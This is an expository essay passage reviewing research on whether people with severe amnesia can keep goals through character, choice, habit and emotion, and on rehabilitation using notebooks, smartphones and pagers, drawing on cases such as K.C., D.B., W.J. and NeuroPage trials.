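Jimmie G., the former sailor in Sacks's essay "The Lost Mariner", had Korsakoff's syndrome and believed that it was still 1945. He seemed adrift except when he was absorbed in Mass or in the garden. He would be a very good example of someone kept steady by character and routine, without notes. But the essay appeared in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat*, one of the books that Aviv's reporting calls into question, and Sacks is the only witness, so it is safer not to rely on this case.

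### The man with a two-second memory

An older German case would be even more striking if it were true. Franz Breundl, known in the literature as Mr. B., breathed carbon monoxide in an accident in 1926. The psychiatrists Ernst Grünthal and Gustav Störring studied him, and Störring, who also filmed him, concluded that he could not keep anything in mind for longer than two seconds. *Remembering Mr B*, by Craver, Graham and Rosenbaum, introduces the film and a translation of Störring's account.

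He was nevertheless considerate towards his wife. If Störring was right, Mr. B. had lost most of his working memory as well as the ability to form lasting memories, so his kindness cannot have depended on remembering even the previous sentence. He must have been disposed to respond kindly to what he saw, such as a tired face or a heavy bag. His case would be about as clear an example of a lasting aim without memory as a person could provide.

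The two-second limit is hard to believe, though. People speak at roughly two and a half words a second, so Mr. B. should have forgotten the beginning of any question longer than about five words. No other patient on record is quite like him. Psychiatrists who later took up the case suspected that much of his amnesia was "hysterical", meaning it had psychological causes, but Grünthal and Störring still maintained that the gas had damaged his brain.

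The dispute matters because it bears on whether new memories could have guided Mr. B. If the gas destroyed his ability to store anything, they could not have. If the cause was psychological, he may have stored a great deal that he could not consciously retrieve, and hidden memories of his marriage could have contributed to his good behavior. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* describes patients of this second sort, who lose access to their past without visible brain damage but keep their habits and what it calls the "internal coherence of life". Since nobody can settle the question now, his case is more useful as an illustration of purpose without memory than as evidence for it.

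### Knowing what one is like

So far the evidence about character is mostly anecdotal. A few researchers have tested whether people with amnesia know what sort of person they are, which is a related question.

Psychologists have proposed two ways people might know their own character traits. A woman considering whether she is generous might recall times when she gave something away and work out the answer from them, or she might look up a stored summary ("I am generous") without recalling any examples. It is hard to tell which of these healthy people do, because they have both the summaries and the examples. Researchers can find out by studying patients who have lost the examples.

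Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996), in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, tested W.J., an 18-year-old student who fell and hit her head in the first week of her second quarter at college. Five days after the fall, they read her 24 cue words and asked her to recall a personal event from the past six months for each one. She recalled none, while three women of about her age recalled an event for 96% of the words. She knew which classes she had taken but could not remember attending any of them.

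That same day she rated how well each of 80 traits had described her since she came to college, on a scale from "not at all" to "definitely". She rated them again four weeks later, after her memory had returned. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. For two other students who had never lost their memories, the correlation was 0.78. W.J.'s boyfriend also rated her, and his ratings correlated with hers at 0.65, the same as for the other two couples.

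While she was amnesic, she accepted 19 unflattering descriptions of herself, including "boring" and "undependable", and rejected eight flattering ones, so her consistency did not come only from flattering herself. Klein and colleagues also considered whether she was describing herself as she had been in high school, a period she remembered better. Her ratings of her high school self correlated at 0.53 with her later ratings of herself at college, compared with 0.74 for the ratings of herself she made while amnesic. The difference was significant by a one-tailed test but would not have been by a stricter two-tailed test, so it is only modest evidence that she knew how college had changed her.

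W.J. had mainly retrograde amnesia, and it cleared up. Apart from about 45 minutes after her fall, she formed new memories normally. D.B. is closer to the other patients. He was 78 when his heart stopped during a game of basketball and his brain ran short of oxygen. Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002), in *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*, report that he could not recall a single event from his life and quickly forgot whatever he had just been told. He had also lost some general knowledge, and said that British explorers discovered America around 1812.

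D.B. rated himself on 60 traits twice, a week apart, and his daughter rated him too. Two healthy people his age and their children did the same. D.B.'s ratings agreed with each other and with his daughter's about as well as the healthy participants' ratings agreed with each other and with their own children's. Any two people might tend to agree on such a list, because most people are more polite than cruel, so the researchers also compared D.B.'s self-ratings with the ratings the other two participants' children had given their own parents. The average correlation was 0.30, less than half the correlation between his ratings and his daughter's.

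D.B.'s knowledge of other people was less well preserved. His ratings of his daughter correlated with her ratings of herself at only 0.23, compared with 0.61 for the healthy parents. He became so upset during the memory tests that the researchers sometimes had to stop, but he enjoyed rating himself. He volunteered remarks such as "I always try to be considerate to others," but never gave an example.

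Endel Tulving had already done a similar study with K.C. in 1993. K.C. judged a list of traits on two occasions, and his mother judged how well they fitted him. Tulving reported the results as percentages, so they can't be compared directly with the correlations.

| Patient | Agreement between the patient's two ratings | Agreement with someone close |
|---|---|---|
| K.C. | 78% | 73%, with his mother |
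| W.J., 80 traits, four weeks apart | 0.74 (controls 0.78) | 0.65, with her boyfriend (controls 0.65) |
| D.B., 60 traits, one week apart | 0.69 (controls 0.74) | 0.64, with his daughter (controls 0.62) |

K.C.'s result is especially interesting because the accident had changed him from a troublemaker into a reserved man. If his mother rated him as he was after the accident, he must have learned about his new character without remembering any of the occasions on which he showed it. D.B.'s ratings are weaker evidence of such learning because he took the tests about two months after his heart attack, so he and his daughter could both have been describing the man they had known for decades.

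Each of the three studies involves one patient and at most three healthy people for comparison. They also measure agreement between descriptions, and a father and daughter can share a mistaken view of the father. Still, the same pattern appeared in three people with quite different injuries, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that people can know what they are like without remembering what they have done.

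### What character can do for a goal

A person with amnesia can use what she knows about herself to recover a plan she has forgotten. Suppose she finds a half-packed suitcase on her bed and a train ticket to her sister's town on the dresser. If she knows that she is close to her sister and hates to be late, she can work out what she was doing and finish packing. The memory researcher Shayna Rosenbaum, who worked with K.C., told New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) that patients like him can compensate in this general way, by drawing on what they still know about the world and themselves.

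A person with amnesia who knows her own character can also use that knowledge to check her notes. K.C. knew that he was polite, so he would have had good reason to doubt a note telling him to insult a neighbor. The check isn't foolproof, because someone who knows her well can write a false note that sounds just like her. In *Memento*, Leonard writes himself a false note about Teddy and later believes it because it fits his view of himself as a man hunting his wife's killer.

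Traits are too general to pick out a particular project. A considerate man might visit his aunt, mend a neighbor's fence or write to an old friend, but he can't tell from his character which of these he promised to do. D.B. had an extreme form of this problem. He could describe his own character as reliably as anyone his age, but Mullally and Maguire note that he could not project himself into the future.

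The published accounts of H.M., K.C. and Wearing fit the narrower version of the argument from memory, in which only goals adopted after the injury need a record. They don't describe any of the three men carrying out a new project over weeks without notes or other people's help. The things the men kept up were older or more general, such as being useful to scientists, treating people well, making music or loving one's wife. None of these required them to know what they had done the day before.

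H.M.'s wish to be helpful lasted for years in the same way that a mother's wish for her children to be safe does. A mother can want this for twenty years, though she spends most of that time asleep, at work or thinking about something else. Her wish lasts because she is disposed to act on it whenever her children need her, not because she remembers when she first had it or what she last did about it. Someone who thinks goals need memory could instead say that H.M. had many short-lived wishes to be helpful, one for each occasion, which resembled each other because they came from the same brain. But it is hard to apply this way of counting only to people with amnesia, because the mother's wish could be divided up too.

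## Laboratory tests of choice and learning in people with amnesia

H.M. could act on his wish to help whenever someone gave him the chance, but many goals require giving up something now for something better later. A woman saving for a trip next summer has to care about the trip when she sees a coat she could buy today. Psychologists measure how much people care about later rewards by asking them to choose between a reward now and a better one later. The method suits people with amnesia because they can see both options while they decide.

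### Choosing between now and later

Most people would rather have $100 today than $100 in a year. The longer they have to wait for a reward, the less it is worth to them now, which psychologists call delay discounting. To measure it, a researcher asks someone to choose between $100 in a year and a smaller sum today, and varies the smaller sum until the person likes both options equally. If that happens at $80, $100 in a year is worth $80 to that person now.

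Researchers often describe the overall pattern with a hyperbola,

*V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*),

where *V* is the present value of a reward *A* that arrives after a delay *D*, and *k* measures impatience. The woman in the example has *k* = 0.25 per year, because 100/1.25 = 80. By the same formula, $100 in five years is worth about $44 to her. To a very impatient person with *k* = 4, it would be worth less than $5.

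*The sign effect in temporal discounting does not require the hippocampus* (Patt, Strang and Verfaellie, 2024) compared six amnesic patients with 14 healthy people of similar age, education and verbal IQ. The study used ten delays, from one day to five years. A participant might first choose between $50 now and $100 in three months. If she took the $50, the program offered her less the next time, and each answer cut the remaining range roughly in half. After four or five answers, the program had found the sum worth as much to her as the delayed $100. The patients discounted future gains normally.

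Donna Kwan and her colleagues had already tested K.C., who could not recall a single event from his life, using rewards of $100 and $2,000 and delays of up to ten years. Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, compare his choices with those of 18 healthy people. K.C. was willing to wait if the later reward was big enough, and his choices were statistically indistinguishable from those of people his age. He should have taken almost any immediate sum if only the present mattered to him, and always chosen the larger sum, however late, if time meant nothing to him, but he did not follow either pattern. Three other patients, D.G., D.A. and H.C., also chose like healthy people.

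In her dissertation, *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, Kwan (2015) also tested how patients weigh risk, such as when choosing between a sure sum and a chance of winning $250. The patients were about as sensitive to the odds as healthy people, although they had trouble imagining their own futures in any detail.

Patients also treat future losses much as other people do. Most people are more eager to bring a $100 gain forward than to put off a $100 loss, perhaps because they dread the loss while they wait for it. Patt and colleagues found a normal difference between gains and losses in their six patients, although some psychologists had suggested that this dread depends on imagining the future event. Patt and colleagues suggest that patients can rely on general knowledge about themselves. A man who knows that he hates owing money can decide to pay a bill today without picturing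 himself worrying about it next month.

These results come from very few people. Patt and colleagues calculated that with six patients and 14 controls they could reliably detect only large differences, of at least 1.26 standard deviations. A group of patients could therefore be noticeably more impatient than average without the study detecting it. The samples also overlap. The test scores of these six patients match those of the six in *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, which reports that the patients' timing was abnormal when they made value-based choices. One of the six had a general memory score of 86, less than one standard deviation below average, so not all of them were as impaired as Angie or K.C.

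Other evidence suggests that hippocampal damage can make individuals less patient. According to *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain*, rats with such damage discount later rewards more steeply. *Subjective Time in Dementia* reports that in Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment, worse episodic memory and future thinking are associated with steeper discounting. However, rats have to learn the delays from experience, so a rat with a poor memory may do badly for that reason. Alzheimer's disease also damages much more of the brain than the hippocampus. Neither finding shows that a person with amnesia who can read both options will choose impatiently.

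Money may also make the choice too easy. *A Critical Role for the Hippocampus in the Valuation of Imagined Outcomes* opens with a choice between a can of beer today and a bottle of champagne in a week, and argues that tests with money may miss processes that matter in everyday life. Everyone knows that $100 is more than $80, but a person may need to imagine drinking the champagne to judge whether it is worth the wait. Normal results in tests with money are therefore weaker evidence about goals such as a happier marriage or a garden full of roses.

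Healthy people discount later rewards less if they imagine the future while they choose. In 2015, Daniela Palombo and colleagues tested whether this also works for people with amnesia. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* summarizes their finding that people with amnesia discounted normally without a prompt. Being asked to imagine spending the later reward made the healthy people more patient, but not those with amnesia.

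In Kwan's study, by contrast, most patients became more willing to wait when cued with events in their own futures, even though they could not describe those events in detail. The difference in cues may explain the different results. If a patient knows that his niece is getting married in June, a mention of the wedding may make June seem more important to him without his having to picture the ceremony. An instruction to imagine spending $100 contains no such fact, so he has to invent a scene. This explanation is a guess, and with so few patients the results could also differ by chance. If it is right, a note that includes the reason a goal matters could help a patient stick to it better than a note with only instructions.

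### Whether people with amnesia are stuck in time

The debate about K.C. and time began with an interview in which Endel Tulving asked him what he would be doing the next day. K.C. was silent for 15 seconds, then said he didn't know. Asked to describe his state of mind, he said it was blank and compared it to swimming in the middle of a lake with nothing to hold him up. Many writers concluded that people with amnesia like his live in a permanent present.

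Craver and colleagues think this conclusion depends on using one phrase in two senses. Some researchers say that K.C. lacks "temporal consciousness". He does lack it if the phrase means the ability to relive past events and imagine future ones. But the same researchers also use it to mean awareness of one's past, present and future in general. Someone could have that awareness without being able to relive anything, just as most people know when they were born without remembering it.

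K.C. had much of this awareness. He knew that he had finished high school and that his brother had died. When the researchers asked him to place 15 events from his life on a timeline, he put ten in the right order. He didn't know about four of the other five, such as the time he permed his hair. But he placed events too close together and too near the present, and he consistently thought he was about ten years younger than he was.

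He also understood how the past differs from the future. He said that people can change the future "by doing different things" but cannot change the past, and that a murderer can never undo the murder. When asked why a future event will not always be in the future, he answered, "Because time moves on." D.B., the heart patient who could reliably describe his own character, could also answer questions like these.

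Someone might say all this without caring about it, so the researchers also gave K.C. a questionnaire about attitudes to time. He scored in the first percentile for living for present pleasure, and only slightly higher for believing that he has no control over what happens to him. His highest scores were for feeling positive about his past and for concern with his future. These results fit his choices about money. They could also partly reflect how calm and passive he became after the accident, since a man with few strong desires is unlikely to describe himself as a pleasure-seeker.

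The evidence about regret is weaker. Economists know a puzzle called the Allais paradox, after Maurice Allais, which goes roughly like this:

- People first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain $1 million in the first case and the chance of $5 million in the second. This is inconsistent, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million taken away from each. One explanation is that people expect to regret giving up a certain $1 million if they end up with nothing. K.C. was as prone to the inconsistency as healthy people, so Craver and colleagues infer that he was sensitive to future regret. But people may just like certainty, in which case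 K.C.'s choices are weak evidence about regret.

K.C. could define regret in conversation, and said that a person who felt it might "try to make it right". But he could not think of anything that he, his mother or Richard Nixon might regret. He had the same difficulty with Tulving's question about tomorrow. He understood the idea of a future and could choose sensibly when someone gave him two possible futures to choose between, but he could not come up with one himself.

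Craver and colleagues are therefore right that K.C. was not stuck in the present in any strong sense. He valued later rewards, which is one requirement for pursuing a goal. But their tests never required him to think of an option, start on it or check whether it was working, so a person could pass all of them and still rely on others every day to suggest things to do.

### Learning from wins and losses

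Researchers often use a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task to test whether people can learn from the results of their choices. *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* gives the rules. A player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Two decks pay more per card but carry heavier penalties.

| | Two risky decks | Two safe decks |
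|---|---|---|
| Average win per card | $100 | $50 |
| Wins over ten cards | $1,000 | $500 |
| Penalties over ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result over ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

A player who draws only from the risky decks loses $2,500 over the whole game, and one who draws only from the safe decks gains $2,500. The player can't learn this from any single card and has to combine the results of many draws.

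In 2009, Rupa Gupta and colleagues gave the task to five patients with damage to the hippocampus. The patients did not develop a preference for the better decks. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018) note in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* that this was true whether or not the patients had to wait six seconds between cards. The patients therefore failed even without extra time to forget the last card.

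In *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour in a person with episodic amnesia*, Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues (2016) tested K.C. to see whether indifference to later losses could explain the patients' choices. On the Iowa task, he also failed to learn which decks were better, and he slightly preferred short-term gains. But he was neither impulsive nor drawn to risk on the Toronto Gambling Task, which separates impulsiveness from a taste for risk and does not require players to remember earlier outcomes.

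K.C. therefore probably had trouble on the Iowa task because he could not add up the results of his earlier choices. This fits with his normal choices about money when he could see all the information he needed. It also suggests an easy remedy that his testers did not try. If he had kept a running total for each deck on paper, he could have compared four numbers instead of trying to remember dozens of cards.

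Researchers disagree about whether amnesia always prevents this sort of learning. Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion-based learning*, conclude from their review that people with profound amnesia can still learn in complex ways from emotion. They argue that players develop a gut feeling about each deck, which need not depend on remembering particular cards. But K.C. and Gupta's five patients failed the task, which shows that this feeling does not always develop within 100 draws. Patients with damage to the amygdala or frontal lobes may also fail for reasons other than memory, so differences in injuries may explain some of the disagreement.

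Outcomes in daily life are often as noisy as the cards. A patient who buys fish from two shops may get a bad piece from the better shop and a good piece from the worse one. A healthy customer gradually notices which shop sells her bad fish more often. The patient can still want good fish and be willing to walk further for it, but without a record of her purchases she may go back to the worse shop for years.

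### Imagining and planning

K.C.'s blank answer about tomorrow left open whether people with amnesia have trouble imagining the future in particular or imagining in general. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) asked five patients and ten healthy people to imagine ten scenes and describe them in as much detail as possible. Seven were ordinary places, such as a beach or a museum, and three were possible events in the person's own future, such as one next weekend. The results were the same for both types of scene, so the trouble was not specific to the future.

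| Average score | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Overall richness, out of 60 | 27.5 | 45.1 |
| Statements about where things were | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| People, animals and objects | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Thoughts, feelings and actions | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| How well the scene held together | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Participants' own sense of being there, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

Hassabis and colleagues concluded that the patients could think of things to put in a scene but could not assemble them into a coherent space. The patients had a reminder of the instructions in front of them, so they did not lose track of the task. They also did not seem to lack the necessary facts, since one patient did no better when the researchers gave him pictures, sounds and smells that belonged in the scenes.

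One of the five, known as P01, was densely amnesic but imagined scenes as well as the healthy people did. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, looked for another patient like him and found that Jon, the gardener's assistant, could also imagine scenes normally. Both men had lost about half the volume of each hippocampus, but the remaining tissue was still active, and both could recognize some things they had seen before. H.C. can also construct future scenes, according to *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*. So people with poor memory for events often have poor imagination too, but not always.

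The tests may also make patients look worse than they are. Researchers often give patients a single word and ask them to describe a future event connected with it. Kwan instead used specific cues with personal meaning, and patients with mild or moderate amnesia described future events noticeably better. A specific cue supplies part of what the patient would otherwise have to search for. An entry such as "Saturday: lunch at Anne's, bring the blue chairs" may therefore help a patient think ahead more than "Saturday: lunch" would.

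Some planning doesn't require picturing the scene. A woman organizing a party can work out that ten guests need ten chairs without being able to picture the room. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) asked patients with damage to both hippocampi to reason about how events might have gone differently. The patients did about as well as healthy people, and could take an event apart, add new elements and change the order in which things happened. Planning requires much the same operations, so some of what people need to plan seems to survive the damage. Picturing the room would still help the woman notice problems that were not on her list, such as a table blocking the guests' way.

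Signy Sheldon, Mary Pat McAndrews and Morris Moscovitch tested problem-solving more directly in 2011. In tasks of the kind they used, people hear the beginning and end of a story and have to supply the middle. For example, a woman moves to a neighborhood where she knows nobody, and at the end she has many friends. There is no single correct answer, but a good one contains several steps that would plausibly lead to the ending. People with temporal lobe epilepsy gave fewer useful steps than healthy people, and older adults gave fewer than younger ones. These results suggest that even a moderate loss of episodic memory makes open-ended problems harder. Most of the participants had far less memory loss than K.C., however, so the results don't show how a severely amnesic person would do.

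Lonni Sue Johnson, who could devise strategies only for the simplest problems, fits this pattern, but her brain damage was very extensive. A taxi driver with damage largely to the hippocampus is a more informative example. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* (Rubin, Watson and colleagues, 2014) reports that he still had a good general sense of his city and knew its landmarks. He could drive some routes but got into difficulty when he had to leave the main roads. He had learned the streets long before he became amnesic, so his difficulty can't have come from failing to store new information. He seems to have had trouble putting old knowledge together into a new route, as Angie did when she met a detour.

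Rubin and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people looked at objects on a grid through a small moving window. Healthy people remember the objects and their places better when they control the window, presumably because they can go back to whatever they are unsure about. Amnesic patients did worse when they had control. To decide where to look next, a person has to know what she has already seen and what she is missing. A patient looking for a new apartment would have the same problem, even if she knew exactly what she wanted.

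Rubin and colleagues expect someone who cannot remember particular people and occasions to act on general knowledge. Their example is a host who pours wine for everyone, regardless of what each guest likes. She still wants her guests to enjoy themselves, and pouring wine for everyone is a reasonable policy if she cannot remember who doesn't drink.

### Learning that patients cannot recall

The woman with two fish shops would find it easier to learn which shop to avoid if one of them always sold bad fish. In *Robust habit learning in the absence of awareness*, Bayley, Frascino and Squire (2005) gave two profoundly amnesic men, E.P. and G.P., a task with this kind of consistency. The men saw pairs of objects and had to choose one from each. The same object in a pair was always correct, and the men found out after each choice whether they had been right.

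Healthy people can memorize a short list of such pairs in a session or two, but E.P. and G.P. needed many weeks. At the start of each session they could not describe the task or the objects, yet they gradually improved until they scored 95% and 100%. According to an account published by UCSD, where Squire worked, a researcher asked one of them how he knew which object to choose. He pointed to his head and said, "somehow or another the hand goes for it."

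The men's learning was rigid. When the researchers presented the objects all together instead of in pairs, the men could no longer pick out the correct ones. Someone who had memorized the answers could have done this easily. Squire thinks the same slow learning explains how E.P. could walk around his neighborhood without getting lost, though it presumably would not have helped him draw a map.

E.P. and G.P. learned from outcomes, but K.C. and Gupta's patients did not, probably because the tasks differed. For E.P., the same choice was right every time, and he made it repeatedly for weeks. In the gambling task, a good deck sometimes produces a loss, and the game ends after 100 cards. A patient may therefore be able to form a habit that serves a goal if the same situation keeps recurring, which therapists can arrange. Such a habit can't help him with a problem he meets only once.

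Feelings carry over more quickly but contain less information. In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) showed about 20 minutes of film clips to five patients with damage to the hippocampus and five healthy people. The clips were sad on one day and funny on another. The sad ones included a funeral scene from *Steel Magnolias*, according to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event in people with amnesia*.

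Five to ten minutes after the film clips ended, the researchers tested what people remembered. Healthy people recalled about 30 details, while one patient with amnesia recalled none (Medical Xpress, 2010). Overall, the healthy people remembered six to eight times as much as the patients, according to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*. But the patients still felt sad or happy 20 to 30 minutes after the clips, and their sadness lasted longer than the healthy people's. Perhaps knowing that a film caused the sadness helps it fade. Feinstein warned that neglect in a nursing home could similarly leave a patient sad and frustrated without knowing why.

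A lingering mood could affect what a patient does next. If a phone call about an unpaid bill leaves her uneasy, she may look through her papers to find out what is wrong and come across the bill. But she can't tell from the unease alone that a bill caused it, so she might just as well blame her husband. Since the researchers followed the feelings for only about half an hour, the experiment can't show that a mood helps anyone pursue a goal for weeks.

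Learned feelings about particular people can last longer. Tranel and Damasio (1993), in *The Covert Learning of Affective Valence*, studied a man called Boswell, who had completely lost both medial temporal lobes and some neighboring areas. He could not learn any new facts or faces. Yet he came to associate new people with their pleasant or unpleasant behavior, without knowing it. His amygdala was also destroyed, so this learning must depend on other parts of the brain.

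*Subliminal social motivation* retells what may be the same experiment, with a patient of Damasio's called David. Over a week, one person treated him warmly, another treated him neutrally, and a third, a young woman he would normally have liked, treated him coldly and made him sit through boring tests. Afterward he did not recognize any of them in photographs. But when asked whom he would go to for help, he chose the kind person 80% of the time and never chose the cold one. This is a secondhand account of one patient, but it resembles Angie's wariness of a coworker, which she also couldn't explain.

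Boswell's kind of learning would help someone whose goal depends on other people, since he would tend to go back to those who had treated him well, but he would not remember what they had agreed to do for him. A woman with severe amnesia who was saving for a trip could probably weigh its price against the price of the coat as sensibly as anyone, if she could see both. She might also feel uneasy about a travel agent who had once been rude to her. But unless she kept notes, she would have trouble comparing the agents' prices over several months or foreseeing what she would need when she arrived.

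## Rehabilitation studies of notebooks, calendars and phones

A woman with severe amnesia who keeps notes on travel agents' prices still has to remember to look at them. Therapists have worked on this problem for decades, using tests that nobody ran with Angie. They give a patient a memory aid, count how often she does what she meant to do, and sometimes take the aid away to see whether she gets worse.

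The rehabilitation studies mostly measure prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, such as taking a pill at nine or phoning the dentist on Friday. These tasks are much smaller than raising children or managing projects, but a long project consists largely of tasks like these.

### How researchers test a memory aid

A patient may do better with a new aid only because she is recovering from her injury. To rule this out, researchers often use a single-case design known as ABAB, in which A is a period without the aid and B a period with it. Suppose a man takes 50% of his pills in the first period, 90% once he has a phone that reminds him, 50% after the researchers take the phone away, and 90% when they return it. Recovery can't explain the drop in the third period. The design needs only one patient, which is useful because severe amnesia is rare and patients differ widely.

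Withdrawing the aid is a less informative test if the benefit outlasts the aid. A patient who now takes his pills at breakfast out of habit may continue without the phone, and it is hard to tell whether he learned the habit by using the phone or simply recovered. Withdrawing a useful aid can also be unethical. Researchers can instead leave it in place and track problems it doesn't address, such as losing keys. If only the tasks with reminders improve, general recovery is an unlikely explanation.

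With larger groups, researchers can run a crossover trial. They randomly choose half the participants to get the aid first while the other half wait, and then the groups swap.

### Teaching someone to use a notebook

In 1989 McKay Sohlberg and Catherine Mateer published a three-stage program for teaching people with memory problems to use a notebook. A presentation by the psychologist Bergquist (2020) lists sections such a notebook might have, including a daily schedule, things to do, a log, contacts and background about the patient's life. It describes the stages as follows:

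1. In the acquisition stage, the patient learns what each section is called, what it is for and how to use it.
2. In the application stage, she practices using the notebook for everyday sorts of tasks in the clinic, with prompts and feedback.
3. In the adaptation stage, she uses it in ordinary settings, and the therapist continues to prompt and correct her.

Therapists teach the first stage by methods that suit a poor memory. One is errorless learning, in which the therapist supplies the right answer before the patient can guess wrong. This helps because a patient who writes an appointment in the wrong section may forget being corrected and repeat the mistake. Another is spaced retrieval, in which the therapist asks the same question after longer and longer gaps.

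Kime, Lamb and Wilson describe in *Comprehensive Program of External Cuing to Enhance Procedural Memory* how much practice it can take to learn to use memory aids. Their patient was a 24-year-old woman with dense amnesia after a car accident and a prolonged epileptic seizure. After two weeks in their day program she still could not find the toilet. They gave her a datebook containing her schedule, maps and the names of her therapists, and a watch that chimed every hour to remind her to check it. For practice, therapists gave her messages to deliver to other therapists. They also wrote out the steps of almost every complicated task in her day.

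In the first 21 days she checked the datebook after 47.6% of the chimes, even with a lot of prompting. After 64 days in the program she had checked it by herself after every chime for seven days in a row, and she was still doing so 4, 7 and 13 months after she left. The later figures are less certain because she began recording her own checks after 33 days, and she could have initialed an hour when she hadn't looked.

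A test of prospective memory gives better evidence. The patient had to carry out several tasks during the session and could use any method to remember them, including notes. The first time, she took no notes and scored 40%. Forty days later, she took a few incomplete notes and scored 80%. When she left the program, she took notes without prompting, checked them often and scored 90%. She had acquired the habit of writing things down even though she did not remember having taken the test before.

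The two amnesic men who learned over many weeks to pick the right object from each pair could not use what they had learned when the objects appeared in a new arrangement. A notebook gets around this rigidity. A patient can learn to open it by repetition because the action is always the same, but what she reads there can be different every day.

### Training people to use phones

Svoboda and Richards (2009), in *Compensating for anterograde amnesia*, applied the same idea to smartphones, using an ABAB design with RR, a woman with moderate to severe memory impairment. Baldwin and Powell (2014), in *Google Calendar*, report that RR learned to use the phone's calendar for the study's tasks, then began using it for other everyday activities and taught herself to use to-do lists and games. She was doing about as well 18 months later. But she completed fewer tasks with a different smartphone she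 hadn't been trained to use, so what she had learned was partly specific to the first phone.

Svoboda and her colleagues then trained ten people whose memory problems had various causes. The trainers gave each person enough prompts to get every step right, then gradually withdrew the prompts. All ten learned to operate a phone or pocket organizer without help. They coped better in daily life with the device than without it, according to questionnaires and tasks such as making phone calls at set times. Six lived with relatives, who confirmed the improvement. All ten had kept their gains 12 to 19 months after the program. They still had the devices then, so the follow-up shows that they could keep using an aid, but not that their memories had improved.

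Memory Key's *Smartphone training helps people with serious memory impairment regain independence* notes that people with such impairments tend not to use electronic aids. Lack of training is probably one reason. Gopi, Wilding and Madan (2022), in *Memory rehabilitation*, conclude that memory aids are widely used but that people need intensive training to use them well.

It is less clear that the training must prevent mistakes. In a randomized trial, 38 people with brain injuries, mostly strokes, spent two hours learning to use a reminder app. Right after the session, those who had learned by trial and error were more proficient than those given systematic step-by-step instruction. People with mild memory problems may remember their mistakes well enough to learn from them, but someone with dense amnesia can't, so this result may not apply to patients like Kime's.

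A person who knows how to use a calendar may still forget to put anything in it. Researchers in Scotland built an app called ApplTree that asks users four times a day whether they need to set a reminder. According to a summary from Scotland's Chief Scientist Office, these prompts made the app more useful in a small trial. Unlike the hourly chime, the app reminds people to write notes as well as to read them.

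### Alarms and pagers

Baldwin and Powell point out that remembering to check a notebook is itself a memory task. An alarm removes that task. They describe a 2011 crossover trial in which 12 people with brain injuries used both a paper diary and Google Calendar, which sent text messages to their phones. Both aids helped, but people remembered significantly more with Google Calendar, and they said the timed alerts were its best feature.

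The largest trial of alarms tested NeuroPage, a service that sends reminders to a pager at scheduled times. Staff program the reminders, so the user has little to learn. In 2001 Barbara Wilson and her colleagues reported a crossover trial with 143 people aged 8 to 83 who had problems with memory, planning, attention or organization, mostly after a head injury or stroke. More than 80% of those who finished were significantly more successful at everyday tasks with the pager than before they had it.

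The researchers later published separate figures for the 63 people with head injuries. Participants chose their own tasks, and the table shows the share they completed over two weeks at each stage.

| Group | At the start | Seven weeks later | After another seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pager first | 47.1% | 71.8%, with the pager | 67.2%, after returning it |
| Pager second | 47.9% | 49.1%, still waiting | 73.6%, with the pager |

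The waiting group barely changed, so recovery can't explain the improvement in the other group. The people who had returned their pagers still kept about four-fifths of their gains. Seven weeks of prompts at the same times each day had probably given many of them routines they could follow on their own.

*Compensatory strategies for acquired disorders of memory and planning* (2008) reports that 36 people with strokes also improved with the pager but returned to their starting level once it was gone. As a group, they were older and more recently injured, and had poorer executive function, the ability to plan and control one's actions. Among the people with head injuries, those with poorer executive function also kept less of the benefit. So an alarm can help someone build a habit, but this seems to depend on abilities other than memory.

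Any message might help, if only by interrupting people whose attention has wandered. To check for this, a trial sent 38 people with multiple sclerosis reminders in one period and texts such as news headlines and sports updates in another. They forgot fewer of the tasks in their diaries when they got reminders, but they did not rate their everyday memory as any better.

An alarm adds more than information. *Long-term compensatory treatment of organizational deficits in a patient* (Fish, Manly and Wilson, 2008) describes R.P., a 60-year-old woman with average memory for her age. Bleeding in her brain and its complications had damaged both frontal lobes, and she had great trouble starting what she intended to do. In one test she had 15 minutes to try five tasks. She tried only two, although she could state the aim correctly before and after the test and got a reminder halfway through.

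R.P. and her husband wanted to shorten her morning and evening routines, the first of which they estimated took five hours. They also wanted her to take her medication without his prompting. The researchers tried a paper checklist and a pager in separate periods, with neither in use between them. The checklist made no difference to her morning routine but shortened her evening routine by about 13 minutes. The pager shortened her morning routine by about 61 minutes and her evening routine by about 37, and she took every dose of her medication without her husband's prompting. When the researchers took the pager away, she immediately returned to her previous habits.

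R.P. filled in the checklist diligently, so she hadn't forgotten about it. The pager seems to have worked better than the checklist because it bleeped loudly and interrupted whatever she was absorbed in. Later it also sent her the message "stop and think about what you're doing" a few times a week. This message contained no information about her goals, which she already knew.

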